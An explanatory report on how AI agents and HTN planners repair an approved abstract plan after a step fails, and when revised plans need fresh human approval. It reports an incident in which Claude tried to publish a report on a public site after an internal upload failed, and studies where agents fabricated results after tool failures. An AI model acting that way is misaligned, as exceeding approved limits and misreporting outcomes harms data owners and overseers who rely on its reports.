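# When a step fails: repairing an approved abstract plan and deciding when to ask for approval again

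## What is an approved abstract plan, and how does a step of it fail?

An abstract plan is a short list of high-level steps, with their order and any limits on how to carry them out. In many uses of automated planning and of AI agents (systems built on a language model that act through software tools), a person reads and approves such a list, then leaves the system to work out the concrete actions. Planning researchers use the term "refinement" for replacing a high-level step with more concrete ones, down to actions a machine can execute. Much of this happens after the approval, often while the work is under way. Some of the concrete actions will fail, and the system then has to retry, choose another way or change the plan. The person who approved the plan may never learn which it did.

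The rest of this report uses one invented example. A company wants to move its customer database. An agent proposes four steps: back up the database, copy it to a new server, check the copy, and switch users over. The engineer in charge approves the plan with two limits. Customer data must stay on company machines, and the old server must stay untouched until the switch. The agent starts on step 1 and finds that the backup disk is full.

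### Why people approve plans and not every action

The simplest reason is the number of actions. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that builds engineering simulations, where even a simple task takes dozens of software operations, plus an unpredictable number more for trial and error. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at defined points, because it becomes impossible for people to approve each action as chains of actions grow.

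Users' attention is also limited. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests to perform single actions but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This gap suggests that people engage more with plans than with repeated permission prompts. It does not prove that they review plans well, because most single commands are harmless and a user may reject a plan simply because it solves the wrong problem.

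Finally, many details do not exist yet when a plan is approved. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for next Monday's weather in Paris and Nice, and Tuesday's in Nice. The paper's planner tracks only whether some city's coordinates and some date are available, because it cannot predict what the tools will return. Its plan has five actions: one city lookup, one date lookup and three forecasts. Carrying it out takes seven calls, because Nice needs its own city lookup and Tuesday needs its own date lookup.

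MarkovSim shows what a person might actually sign. The plan consists of stages, and each stage of steps. Every step states an objective, an approach and a way to verify the result, but contains no code. The engineer approves the plan, the agent then writes the code, and if an approach proves invalid the two revise it together. (In the published tests another AI agent played the engineer, so they are not evidence about human reviewers.)

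This kind of approval leaves open the commands, the values passed to them, the tools, and the number of attempts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level argument. For example, the engineer who agreed to "copy it to a new server" has not checked the server's address. But approving a plan is "not blanket permission for any method", as the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) puts it. The scope of approval is the set of ways of carrying out the plan that the approval covers. In the database case, only four short phrases and two limits define that scope.

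### The plan as a tree

Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning has precise terms for these ideas. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Georgievski and Aiello, 2014) traces the approach to NOAH, a planner from 1975. An HTN planner starts with tasks, which are activities to perform, and breaks them down using a library of known recipes.

Höller, Bercher and colleagues, in *HTN Plan Repair via Model Transformation*, distinguish two sorts of task. A primitive task, or action, changes the state of the world directly. An abstract task does not, and the planner has to split it into subtasks until only actions remain. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can run, and effects, which are facts that it adds or deletes. If a state *s* is the set of facts that currently hold, an action *a* can run when *s* contains all its preconditions, written prec(*a*)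 ⊆ *s*. Running it deletes the facts in del(*a*) and then adds those in add(*a*), so the new state is (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

A method is one recipe for breaking an abstract task into subtasks. A task often has several methods, and each can have preconditions. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) gives the example of a rescue boat that has to search an island's coast. One method covers the whole coastline and applies if the boat has explored none of it. The other covers only the remaining stretch and applies if the boat has explored part of the coastline.

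The decomposition tree records which method the planner used for each task, with executable actions at the leaves. For the database, at the moment of failure, it looks like this:

```
Move the customer database
├─ 1. Back it up
│     method: export to the backup disk
│     precondition of the method: the backup disk is attached
│     ├─ connect to the backup disk           done
│     ├─ write the export to the disk         failed: disk full
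│     └─ test that the export can be restored not started
├─ 2. Copy it to a new server                 not yet refined
├─ 3. Check the copy                          not yet refined
└─ 4. Switch users over                       not yet refined
```

The engineer approved the root and the four numbered steps. The agent produced everything under step 1. The executed prefix consists of the actions already carried out when the failure is discovered, which here is just the connection to the disk. No new plan can change the fact that those actions happened. This matters little for a connection, but it matters a great deal once users have switched servers.

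A textbook HTN planner fills in the whole task tree before anything runs, but in practice the lower levels are often filled in during execution. *The actor's view of automated planning and acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2014) describes a car terminal in the port of Bremen whose plan has six steps: unload, unpack, store, wait for an order, treat, deliver. That plan is easy to write by hand and never changes. The hard part is turning "store" into concrete operations when the chosen storage area is unavailable.

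### How a step fails

A refinement is a concrete way of doing an abstract step. It fails if, during execution, it doesn't work or is no longer possible. The step itself may still be achievable. For example, if the backup disk is full, it might still be possible to back up the database somewhere else.

The full disk is an example of the simplest kind of failure, in which an action returns an error. The error shows that something went wrong but not always why. Ghallab and colleagues give the example of a robot that fails to open a door. The door may be locked or there may be an obstacle behind it, and these call for different responses. Similarly, a disk may be full because of old files or because it was always too small.

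An outside event can remove a condition that a later step needs, even when every action so far has worked. Suppose that during step 1 another team takes over the storage reserved on the new server. Step 2 can no longer run, but the agent has seen no error. In the rescue simulation of Rizzo and colleagues, waves wash rescued people off the boat, and the agent notices only when it delivers fewer people to the base than it believed were on board.

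Not every surprise of this sort breaks a plan. Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues (2025), in *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*, classify the possibilities by comparing the observed state with the predicted one. If the two match, execution is normal. If they differ, the rest of the plan may still work unchanged. A problem arises when the new state violates a later precondition, which may belong either to an action or to the method that put the action into the plan. For example, suppose the method for step 2 applies only during a nightly maintenance window, and the backup overruns it. Every copy command would still execute, but the reason for choosing those commands no longer holds, and an agent that tests only whether the next command can run will not notice.

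An action that reports success without having its expected effect is harder to spot. Ye and Dang (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent four queries to one commercial data service, changing only the spelling and format of the search terms. A search for vice-presidents at firms in a certain size range returned 28,417 results. Writing "vice_president" where the service expected "vp" returned none. Writing the size range with a hyphen where the service expected a comma returned 160,884, the same number as leaving the size out. All four responses had a success code. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) uses "silent API failure" for a response that looks successful but does not answer the request.

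Language-model agents are much worse at noticing such failures than at noticing explicit errors. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected faults into the tools of six models during multi-step tasks. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials where the tool returned a plausible wrong value. The 58.8% figure overstates how well they detect wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied what agents do after a tool fails. When a tool returned truncated data, 38.3% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. One agent added up half the rows of a sales table and reported the total as 32,000, when it was 48,750. When the system denied access, 78.1% of runs ended with an honest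 report of failure.

Both experiments used models weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, so the percentages will not carry over to those systems, though the pattern probably will to some extent. DeepSeek-V4, the most reliable model that Kaynar and colleagues tested, fabricated answers in 5.5% of all faulted runs but in 27.2% of those with truncated data.

An agent can catch a missing effect only if it has a stated expectation to compare with the result. Rizzo and colleagues write the expected values into the definition of each action, and their agent checks them against the world after the action runs. MarkovSim checks whether each step's code ran and whether the resulting model represents the intended physics. In the database plan, step 3 checks the result of step 2, but nothing in the approved text checks the backup. The agent added the restore test in the tree on its own, and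 could drop it without contradicting the text the engineer approved.

Finally, a step can fail because every known method for it has been tried. In an example from *Acting with Hierarchical Refinement* (Nau, 2025), either of two robots can look for a container. The first drives to a location and its sensor fails, so the control program marks that option as tried and sends the second robot. If no untried option had remained, the task would have failed, and the program would have looked for alternatives one level up the tree.

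Running out of methods shows that the library has no working method for the step, but one may exist outside the library. Shrestha and colleagues likewise note that an exhausted search by their planner proves a request infeasible only with the catalogue of tools it was given. A language-model agent has no fixed library and can keep inventing approaches, so someone has to set a stopping point. In MarkovSim, the agent stops after a fixed number of failed attempts and consults the engineer, who can allow more attempts, end the run or discuss the problem.

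### Why planning further ahead does not prevent failure

A precondition on the export requiring enough free disk space would have caught this failure, unless another program filled the disk between the check and the write. But the planner would also need preconditions for the network, the access rights, the file format and everything else that could go wrong. Höller and colleagues note that planning is feasible only because its models leave out many details of the real system, and any omitted detail may turn out to be critical.

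Part of the difficulty is that predicting an action's effects and performing it take different knowledge. *Deliberative Acting, Online Planning and Learning with Hierarchical Operational Models* (Patra, Mason and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes descriptive models, which specify what an action might bring about, from operational models, which specify how to perform it and how to react as the situation changes. "After the export, a backup exists" is a descriptive model. It is enough to put the four steps in order but not to handle a full disk.

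Ghallab and colleagues argue that it makes sense to leave a plan partial as long as the likely mistakes would be less of a burden than the modelling and information-gathering needed to avoid them. In their example, a traveller going from Trento to Canberra books the flights but does not decide in advance where to have lunch in Milan or how to find the bus in Sydney. The traveller's knowledge is necessarily incomplete, and many steps do not need early thought. Then a problem in Hong Kong delays the flight past the last connection, and the plan has to change anyway. The comparison considers only the burden on whoever is acting, and leaves out the effect on a reviewer who approved the partial plan with a particular way of completing it in mind.

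### Three questions after a failure

A failed step raises three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the system can repair the plan, whether the repaired plan is still the one the reviewer approved, and whether the system should ask a person before it continues.

Whether a repair exists depends on the current state, the part of the plan already executed and the available methods. It also depends on how a repair is defined. Zaidins and colleagues show that three repair algorithms use three different definitions and can solve different sets of problems. All three definitions refer to states, tasks and methods, but not to anyone's consent.

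A repair can work and still be unacceptable, as an incident at Anthropic shows. Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. This would have stored the report, but an automated check blocked it and prompted the user for a decision. Similarly, using an outside storage service would solve the full-disk problem but break the limit that customer data stays on company machines.

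An agent can have technical permission to make a repair that falls outside the approved plan. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that tools should distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended, and refusing a single action from ruling out a whole approach. The agent moving the database may well have credentials for an outside storage service, but the engineer's approval does not cover using them. If the agent carries out a revision outside the scope of approval without a new review, the result is a silent replacement, in which the engineer believes the approved plan is running when a different one is.

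A revision can stay within the approved plan and still warrant asking a person, for instance because it is hard to undo. The Singapore Consensus proposes matching human involvement to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for agent software, includes a sample plan that specifies in advance how to handle a failure, which is to retry once, then use a fallback provider, then go to a human. A re-approval trigger is a condition that stops execution until a person has reviewed the revised plan. It has to fire before the agent takes an irreversible action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* observes that a person who is asked afterward has only been notified and has no control. The engineer, for example, needs to hear about an outside storage service before the customer data reaches it.

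## How do hierarchical planners repair a plan partway through?

When an action fails, for example because the backup disk is full, a hierarchical planner can use the decomposition tree to find the task that the action belonged to, pick another method for that task, and keep the rest of the plan. This is repair, as opposed to replanning, which discards the old plan and makes a new one from the current situation. Repair algorithms differ in where in the tree they start and how far up they go if the first attempt fails.

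### Why starting again is not enough

In classical planning, which has actions and a goal but no hierarchy of tasks, replanning from the current state loses nothing important, because that state already reflects the effects of the executed actions. In HTN planning, a method can also require one action to be followed later by another, and the current state may not record that requirement.

Höller and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toll road. Each stretch of road a car uses in a city centre adds one toll payment to the plan, due when the car leaves the centre. The original plan has three stretches and three payments. After the first stretch, the driver finds the next road closed. A planner that starts afresh from the car's position finds a detour of three more stretches, with three payments. The car ends up using four stretches but paying for only three, because the new plan omits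 the toll for the stretch already driven.

The database move could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the backup method begins by pausing the company's nightly jobs and ends by restarting them. If the export fails in between and the agent makes a new plan from scratch, the new plan may never restart the jobs.

Designers can guard against this by writing methods that are safe to start from any state. Ayan, Kuter and colleagues (2007), in *HOTRiDE*, compared their repair system with calling SHOP, an HTN planner, again after each failure. On evacuation-planning problems, the restarted planner usually reached its goals less often. After the researchers added methods that checked what had already happened, the two did about equally well. Höller and colleagues object that writing methods this way is laborious and error-prone, because the designer has to consider a restart from every intermediate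 state.

*HTN Replanning from the Middle* (Bansod, Patra and colleagues, 2022) compared two planners in an experiment with simulated rescue robots. After a failure, one starts afresh, while the researchers' own planner, IPyHOP, resumes from the point of failure. Of 961 solvable problems, the first planner failed on 493 and IPyHOP on 29. The researchers had written the methods mainly to suit the first planner, so the gap probably does not come from favouring their own.

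### From Shakey to IPyHOP

When a step failed, early systems could do little more than go back to an earlier one. Kambhampati and Hendler (1992), in *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse*, recall a film in which the robot Shakey pushes boxes between rooms and recovers after the head of the laboratory moves them. Shakey's planner, STRIPS, could restart a plan from a suitable earlier step, but it could not change anything inside a stored plan.

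Kambhampati and Hendler's system, PRIAR, records why the plan works as a set of "validations", each linking an effect of one step to a condition that a later step needs. In the database plan, one validation would link the backup produced by the export to the restore test that needs it. When the situation changes, PRIAR looks for three kinds of fault: a condition that no step supplies, a link that the change has broken, and a link that no longer serves any goal. It removes the parts of the plan that are no longer needed and adds new abstract tasks to supply what is missing. The ordinary planner then refines those tasks. In tests, this reduced planning effort by up to one or two orders of magnitude.

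Two systems from 2007 added similar bookkeeping to SHOP. One of them, HOTRiDE, starts at the task directly above the failed action and looks for another way to do that task. It then checks whether later tasks still get the effects they depend on, and repairs any that do not. If it finds no alternative that works, it moves up to the parent task.

The other system, RepairSHOP, also records the methods that the planner never tried. It repairs a plan by moving up from the affected task to the nearest one with an untried alternative. Warfield, Hogg and colleagues (2007), who describe the system in *Adaptation of Hierarchical Task Network Plans*, tested it on 20 delivery problems, removing one fact from the starting situation of each. Repair took 10.7 seconds on average, against 16.9 for planning from scratch. But the final plans kept an average of only 27.2% of the original steps, so even a repair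 that starts from the nearest alternative can replace most of a plan.

IPyHOP takes a simpler approach. It keeps the tree up to the failed action, discards the detail of everything after it, and plans forward from there. This is safe, but it throws away later parts of the plan that may still work.

### IPyHOPPER: try again one level up, then simulate

Zaidins, Roberts and Nau (2023), in *Implicit Dependency Detection for HTN Plan Repair*, extended IPyHOP so that it keeps more of the old plan. Their algorithm, IPyHOPPER, works as follows:

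1. Find the task directly above the failed action and remove the actions below it. Leave the rest of the tree in place.
2. Look for another way to carry out that task from the current state. If there is none, move up to its parent and try there.
3. Once a new way is found, simulate the rest of the plan, checking whether each action can still run.
4. If a later action fails in the simulation, repair the plan at that point in the same way and continue simulating.
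5. If the later failure has no repair, go back to the previous repair and try a different option there.
6. Stop when the whole simulation succeeds, or when the search reaches the root of the tree, which means that no repaired plan exists.

Suppose the agent moving the database has filled in the details of all four steps and has three methods for the backup: exporting to the backup disk, to the new server, or to an outside storage service. When the disk turns out to be full, IPyHOPPER keeps steps 2 to 4 and tries the new server. In simulation, that export takes up space that the copy in step 2 needs. If no method for step 2 can work around this, the algorithm returns to the backup and tries the outside service. The simulation now succeeds, and the repair is complete. The search has worked as designed, but the repaired plan will send customer data outside the company's machines.

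IPyHOPPER relies on simulation because its methods and actions are ordinary Python functions, with no separate list of preconditions that software could analyse. Ordinary functions are easier to write, but the simulation tests only whether actions can run. IPyHOPPER would therefore miss the closed maintenance window in the earlier example.

IPyHOPPER used 34% to 41% less computing time than IPyHOP in three standard test domains. In a simulated underwater-robot competition, it searched less than IPyHOP but produced plans with a higher total action cost.

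### SHOPFixer: find what the change has broken

SHOPFixer, which Goldman, Kuter and Freedman (2020) present in *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*, does more of its work in advance. It is built on SHOP3, a successor to SHOP, and records "causal links" during planning. Each link is written ⟨*e*, *p*, *t*⟩, where *e* is the action that made the fact *p* true and *t* is a later task that needs *p*. *t* may be an action or an abstract task whose method has *p* as a precondition.

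In the earlier example, another team takes over the storage on the new server, so the fact "storage is reserved" becomes false. SHOPFixer looks up the first remaining task that needs that fact, the copy command in step 2. If no remaining task had needed it, the plan would have continued unchanged.

The algorithm then reopens the planner's saved search at the parent of the broken task, updates the state, and plans from there. If that fails, it "backjumps", returning directly to the latest decision relevant to the problem. Ordinary backtracking would undo the most recent decision first, even if it were irrelevant. The search can reopen decisions made before the failure, but it cannot undo actions already taken.

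Because the links include the preconditions of methods, SHOPFixer would detect that the maintenance window had closed. It can also raise false alarms. Goldman and colleagues give the example of a condition that some employee must be sitting at a monitoring station. If the planner recorded a link to one particular employee and that person leaves, SHOPFixer may treat the task as broken even though a colleague is still there. It would then do some unnecessary planning, and might change a part of the plan that would have worked.

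When SHOPFixer repairs a task, it also loses the existing details of the later tasks introduced by the same method. A repair to the backup could therefore lead it to plan the copy, the check and the switch again, perhaps with a different server, even if someone has already looked at those details.

### Rewrite: make the past part of the problem

Höller and colleagues turn the repair into a new HTN problem and give it to an ordinary planner instead of using a special repair algorithm. Their paper doesn't name the method, but Zaidins and colleagues call it Rewrite. Any solution to the new problem must begin with the actions already carried out, so the new plan cannot omit obligations such as the unpaid toll.

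The conversion starts by making a special copy *a*′ of each executed action. If there are *m* executed actions, it also adds *m* + 1 new facts, *l*₀ to *l*ₘ, which act as position markers. Each copy requires the marker before it, deletes that marker and adds the next:

```
prec(a'_i) = prec(a_i) ∪ {l_(i-1)}
add(a'_i)  = add(a_i)  ∪ {l_i}
del(a'_i)  = del(a_i)  ∪ {l_(i-1)}
```

The initial state contains *l*₀, so the first copy can run, then the second, and so on. Every original action now requires *l*ₘ, which becomes true only after the last copy. The goal requires *l*ₘ too, so no solution can leave out the executed prefix.

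The last copy must also add the facts that unexpectedly turned out to be true (*F*⁺) and delete those that unexpectedly turned out to be false (*F*⁻), so that the rest of the plan starts from the state the system observed.

Finally, the conversion replaces each action *a* in a method with an abstract task that the planner can refine into either *a* or one of its copies, so that the methods allow the copies. A copy can therefore appear only where the original action could have. In the toll example, the new plan begins with the two road segments already driven, continues with the detour, and ends with four payments.

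This strictness can rule out a repair that seems obvious. In the database example, the agent has already connected to the backup disk. Suppose every method for exporting elsewhere begins by connecting to a different machine. The library then contains no complete plan that starts with a connection to the backup disk and stores the export somewhere else, so Rewrite finds no repair. IPyHOPPER and SHOPFixer would treat the first attempt as a failed task and start it again in another way. They may repeat actions, which is harmless for a connection but could be serious for a payment.

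*Hierarchical Plan Repair via Plan Recognition and Plan Correction* (Pantůčková and Barták, 2025) presents a way to repair a plan while respecting its hierarchy. It reduces repair to the related problems of recognising which tasks a sequence of actions belongs to and correcting a sequence that does not fit the hierarchy.

### How the three compare

In 2025, Zaidins and colleagues tested the three algorithms on the same plans and disturbances, using three domains from planning competitions. In Rovers, vehicles collect data on another planet and may lose a sample or a line of sight. In Satellite, spacecraft photograph targets and may lose power or calibration. In Openstacks, a factory fills orders and may lose finished products or fail to ship them.

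Rovers and Satellite had 20 problems each, and Openstacks had 30. The researchers ran 50 batches of each domain, with one random disturbance per run, so each algorithm had 1,000 runs in Rovers, 1,000 in Satellite and 1,500 in Openstacks. They stopped any run that reached 300 seconds and counted it as a failure.

| Domain | IPyHOPPER | SHOPFixer | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 100% | 100% | 60–85%, depending on the problem |
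| Rovers | 92.5% | 97.3% | 90.2% |
| Openstacks | 97.0% | 100% | 100% |

The paper gives two different counts of the Rovers failures. Its discussion lists 99 for Rewrite, 35 for SHOPFixer and 97 for IPyHOPPER, of which 78 were timeouts. Its full results table, the source of the Rovers percentages above, lists 98, 27 and 75 respectively. Both counts rank the algorithms in the same order, and in both, most of IPyHOPPER's failures were timeouts.

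A planner can fail to repair a plan because it runs out of time or because it proves that no repair exists. Rewrite usually finished its search of the Rovers problems and proved that no plan met its requirements. IPyHOPPER often ran out of time on problems that could be solved. On the last Rovers problem, IPyHOPPER succeeded in 36% of runs, while SHOPFixer succeeded in all of them. A person deciding what to do next would want to know which kind of failure occurred, but can't find out from a system that reports only "repair failed".

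Rewrite's strictness explains its results in Satellite. In one case, an instrument loses its calibration just before it is due to take a picture. The other two algorithms simply calibrate it again, but the methods in this domain never produce two calibrations without a picture in between, so Rewrite finds no valid plan. In Openstacks, Rewrite solved every problem, partly because the researchers had added a "reset" action to make recovery possible. How often a repair succeeds therefore depends on how the domain is written as well as on the algorithm.

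IPyHOPPER was generally fastest on simple problems, while SHOPFixer did better on large ones. Rewrite was the slowest because it plans the whole task again each time. Its slowness here is little evidence about the approach itself, because no runnable version of Rewrite existed. The researchers had to write their own, and they found only one planner, SHOP3, that could read and solve the converted problems. They advise readers to take the efficiency results with "a large grain of salt". All five researchers had also worked on either SHOPFixer or IPyHOPPER.

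A run counted as successful if it produced a valid repaired plan. The tests did not measure whether anyone who had agreed to the old plan would have accepted the new one.

### Robots that revise plans that still work

Robots need similar mechanisms because their predictions about the world are often wrong. *Foresight and Reconsideration in Hierarchical Planning and Execution* (Levihn, Kaelbling and colleagues, 2013) describes a robot that keeps a stack of plans, with the most abstract at the bottom and the most detailed on top. Each step has a condition under which the rest of the plan is expected to work from there. If an action goes wrong, the robot continues from the latest step in the detailed plan whose condition still holds. If there is no such step, it discards the detailed plan and returns to the more abstract one below.

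In one example, a robot has to put two objects in a cupboard. If an unknown object blocks its arm, it can go back to the step that clears the space. But if it tries to pick up the first object and finds it bolted to the table, no step in any of its four plans still applies. This discovery at the lowest level makes the robot discard all four plans, including the most abstract one, and plan again for the original goal, perhaps with a different object.

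The robot can also change a plan that has not failed. Levihn and colleagues added triggers that make it reconsider when it sees a new object in its way or finds a path at least a metre shorter. They tested this in simulated rooms full of movable obstacles. When the robot replanned only after failures, it picked up or put down objects an average of 3.6 times per run. The triggers reduced this to 1.7 and cut computing time by about a fifth. Replanning after every action reduced the number of pick-ups and put-downs just as much, but took a third more computing time than replanning only after failures.

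These are real gains for a robot crossing a room. But when a plan has been approved, watching for failed steps is not enough, because an agent that finds a faster way to move the database might change the plan while every step is still working.

### How far up a repair can reach

The higher a repair starts, the more of the plan it can change. IPyHOPPER begins just above the failed action and climbs one level at a time. SHOPFixer begins just above the first broken task, which may be high in the tree. For instance, if the method for step 2 no longer applies because the maintenance window has closed, the broken task is step 2 itself. The search then restarts at its parent, "move the customer database", where the planner chose the four steps. Rewrite always starts from the top and can change anything except the actions already carried out.

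All three keep the tasks that the planner originally received. Whether this protects the approved steps depends on what those tasks were. If the planner received the engineer's four steps as its tasks, a repair can change how it carries them out but cannot drop one. If it received the single task "move the customer database" and found the four steps in a method, a repair that goes back to that task can choose another method, which might have only three steps and leave out the check.

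HOTRiDE limits repair more strictly. If the failure reaches one of the tasks that the planner originally received, HOTRiDE reports failure and does not look for another way to do that task. If the four steps were the original tasks, this rule would protect them, but a full disk would end the run immediately, even if another company machine had plenty of space.

None of these algorithms accounts for human approval. IPyHOPPER takes the current state, the tree and the failed action as input, and returns either a repaired plan or a failure. Rewrite takes the original problem, the old solution, the executed actions and the unexpected changes. Neither input marks which parts of the tree a person approved, and neither algorithm can mark a valid plan as needing someone's consent. The engineer's limit on where customer data may go affects the repair only if someone has written it into the planning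 problem, for example as a method precondition.

This research considers people mainly as users whom large changes might confuse. Goldman and colleagues give this possible confusion as a reason for plan stability, which means that a repair should keep as much of the old plan as possible. But a change that alters only a few actions, such as replacing the backup disk with an outside storage service, can still matter a great deal.

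In robotics, repairing a plan without consultation can be an advantage. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026) describes missions in which each local supervisor repairs its own part of a shared plan, which reduces the need for communication.

Some older planning systems made authority part of the design. Tate (1993), in *Authority Management*, describes O-Plan2, which separates the agent that assigns a task from those that plan and execute it. Each agent keeps an agenda, which can include requests from a superior and issues raised by a subordinate, so an execution agent can refer a problem it should not settle alone to its superior. *Mixed Initiative Planning in O-Plan* (Tate, 1994) describes how a user can develop the plan and let the system fill in the details, or leave the planning entirely to the system.

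## When is a repaired plan still a refinement of the original?

A repaired plan may run without errors and still not carry out the planner's original tasks. Researchers use two main definitions of a valid repair, which differ in how they treat work already under way when the failure occurred. The strict definition requires the new plan to account for every action carried out so far, while the permissive one allows the system to abandon a half-finished task and start it again.

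### The strict definition and the permissive one

Höller and colleagues give the strict definition, which Rewrite implements. It applies to the whole sequence of actions, from the first one carried out to the last one still to come, and sets three conditions:

1. The sequence can run from the original starting state.
2. It is a refinement of the original tasks, so a single decomposition tree accounts for every action in it.
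3. It begins with the executed prefix, and the remaining actions can run despite the unexpected change and reach the goal.

Condition 2 exists because designers use methods to express both advice, such as a convenient order of work, and hard rules, such as the toll owed for each stretch of road. The library doesn't mark which is which, so a repair that ignores the hierarchy might break a hard rule. Höller and colleagues considered having the software that runs the plan add any missing obligations, but rejected the idea because the people who write that software may not know the domain.

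SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER use the permissive definition, which requires the unfinished tasks to be achievable from the current state. Goldman, Zaidins and colleagues explain in *A Comparative Analysis of Plan Repair in HTN Planning* that either system may restart any method from its beginning if the method's preconditions hold at that moment. The actions from the abandoned attempt stay in the history but don't have to appear in the new tree.

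Zaidins and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task T that has two methods:

```
Method 1 for T:   a,  b,  c
Method 2 for T:   a', b', c'

Carried out:      a, b            (c can no longer run)
Repair:           a', b', c'
Full history:     a, b, a', b', c'
```

The history passes the permissive test because T was unfinished after *b*, method 2 could start from there, and its three actions completed the task. It fails the strict test, even though all five actions ran correctly, because no method for T produces all five.

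Goldman and colleagues give a more familiar example, in which a traveller takes a bus to the railway station, finds it closed, takes another bus to the airport and flies. This is a valid repair of the task "travel to the other city" under the permissive definition but not under the strict one. The rail method includes the bus to the station and the air method includes the bus to the airport, but no method includes both.

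The repaired plan for the satellite that lost its calibration fails the strict test for the same reason. The satellite had already calibrated its instrument and turned to the first target, so preparing the instrument again puts two calibrations in a row, which the methods in that domain never produce.

Probably nobody wrote those methods to forbid a second calibration. Zaidins and colleagues point out that researchers usually make repair problems by modifying older planning problems, which nobody designed for execution or repair. In the toll example, by contrast, only the structure of the methods keeps the number of payments equal to the number of road segments. Goldman and colleagues conclude that the strict definition is better when the library captures which sequences of actions are correct, and the permissive one when the exact route matters less.

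### What each definition lets through

A permissive repair can lose an obligation, but only if the agent replans from high enough in the tree to replace the method that imposed it. Suppose again that the backup method pauses the nightly jobs, exports the data and restarts the jobs. If the export fails and the agent finds another way to do just the export, the rest of the method stays in place and the jobs restart at the end. If the agent instead abandons the whole method after pausing the jobs and picks one that never pauses them, the new plan has no step to restart them. This plan completes the backup and passes the permissive test, but the jobs stay paused. It fails the strict test unless some backup method in the library pauses the jobs without restarting them.

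The strict definition constrains only what has already happened. For example, after a problem in step 1, Rewrite could choose a different new server in step 2.

Zaidins and colleagues describe a traveller who has already checked a bag and ordered a meal when the flight is cancelled. They suggest the best repair would keep existing commitments: paying for the meal, leaving the bag with the same airline, flying to the same airport and staying at the same hotel. Neither definition requires this, because a plan with a different hotel can be just as valid a refinement of "travel to the destination".

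### Conditions on parent methods

SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER both allow restarts, but they check different conditions on the part of the plan that they keep. An action has its own preconditions, written pre(*a*). Zaidins and colleagues also define pre\*(*a*), which adds the conditions that the action inherits from the methods above it:

```
pre*(a) = pre(a) ∪ pre*(m)   if a is the first step of method m
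pre*(a) = pre(a)             otherwise
```

Here pre\*(*m*) contains the preconditions of *m* itself. If the task that *m* carries out is the first step of a higher method, pre\*(*m*) also contains the conditions on that higher method, and so on up the tree.

SHOPFixer requires pre\* to hold for every remaining action, while IPyHOPPER requires only pre. So only SHOPFixer detects that the maintenance window for step 2 has closed, because the first copy command inherits the condition that the window is open from its method.

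But if the window closes after the first copy command, the rest of step 2 still passes both checks, because the condition held when the method began and neither definition requires it to hold after that.

Using these definitions, Zaidins and colleagues prove several results about the repairs that each algorithm can find if it searches long enough:

- Every SHOPFixer solution is also an IPyHOPPER solution, because SHOPFixer checks everything that IPyHOPPER checks and the conditions on methods as well. The reverse is often false, as the closed maintenance window shows.
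- Any solution that both Rewrite and IPyHOPPER can produce is also a SHOPFixer solution. Rewrite's plans satisfy the conditions on all their methods, which is the part that IPyHOPPER leaves out.
- Rewrite can solve some problems that SHOPFixer cannot, and SHOPFixer can solve some that Rewrite cannot.

Only the permissive algorithms can solve the satellite problem. Rewrite can succeed on other problems where they fail, because it can assign past actions to a different method.

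Suppose two backup methods both begin by pausing the nightly jobs. One then exports to the backup disk and the other to a company archive. The archive method must start before midnight. The agent pauses the jobs at 11:50 p.m., intending to use the disk, and finds at 12:10 a.m. that the disk is full. Rewrite can treat the pause as the first step of the archive method, because that method was still allowed to start at 11:50. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER would have to start the archive method at 12:10, which is too late.

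So a history can be a valid refinement under either definition while being invalid under the other. Software that reports "the repaired plan is still a refinement of the original" has to specify which definition it used.

### Plan verification

A repair algorithm looks for a new plan, while plan verification checks a finished one. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) defines verification as deciding whether given tasks can break down into a given executable sequence of actions. Barták (2026), in *On Trustworthy, Explainable, and Verifiable High-Level Autonomy via Hierarchical Planning*, compares verification to an audit. When a surgery, an insurance case or the production of an aircraft goes wrong, the organisation may want to know whether the work followed its official procedure.

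Verifying a plan requires checking that its actions can run, which is easy because software can simulate them one by one. It also requires finding a decomposition tree that produces exactly those actions, which is harder. *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo, 2015) proves that verification is NP-complete, so software can check a proposed tree quickly, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case.

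Their proof uses the vertex cover problem: given a network of points and lines, choose at most *k* points so that every line has a chosen point at one of its ends. Each point becomes an action, and each line becomes a task with two methods, one for each end. The sequence contains a fixed number of copies of every action, and extra tasks use up all the copies that belong to the points left out. The tasks can then produce the sequence only if the vertex cover problem has a solution. None of the actions has preconditions or effects, so the only difficulty is working out which task each action belongs to.

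Verifying a plan is much easier if every method lists its subtasks in a fixed order, as the four-step database plan does. The library of methods then works like a grammar, in which actions are the words, tasks are the types of phrase, and methods are the rules for building phrases. Verifying a plan is like parsing a sentence, and takes time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

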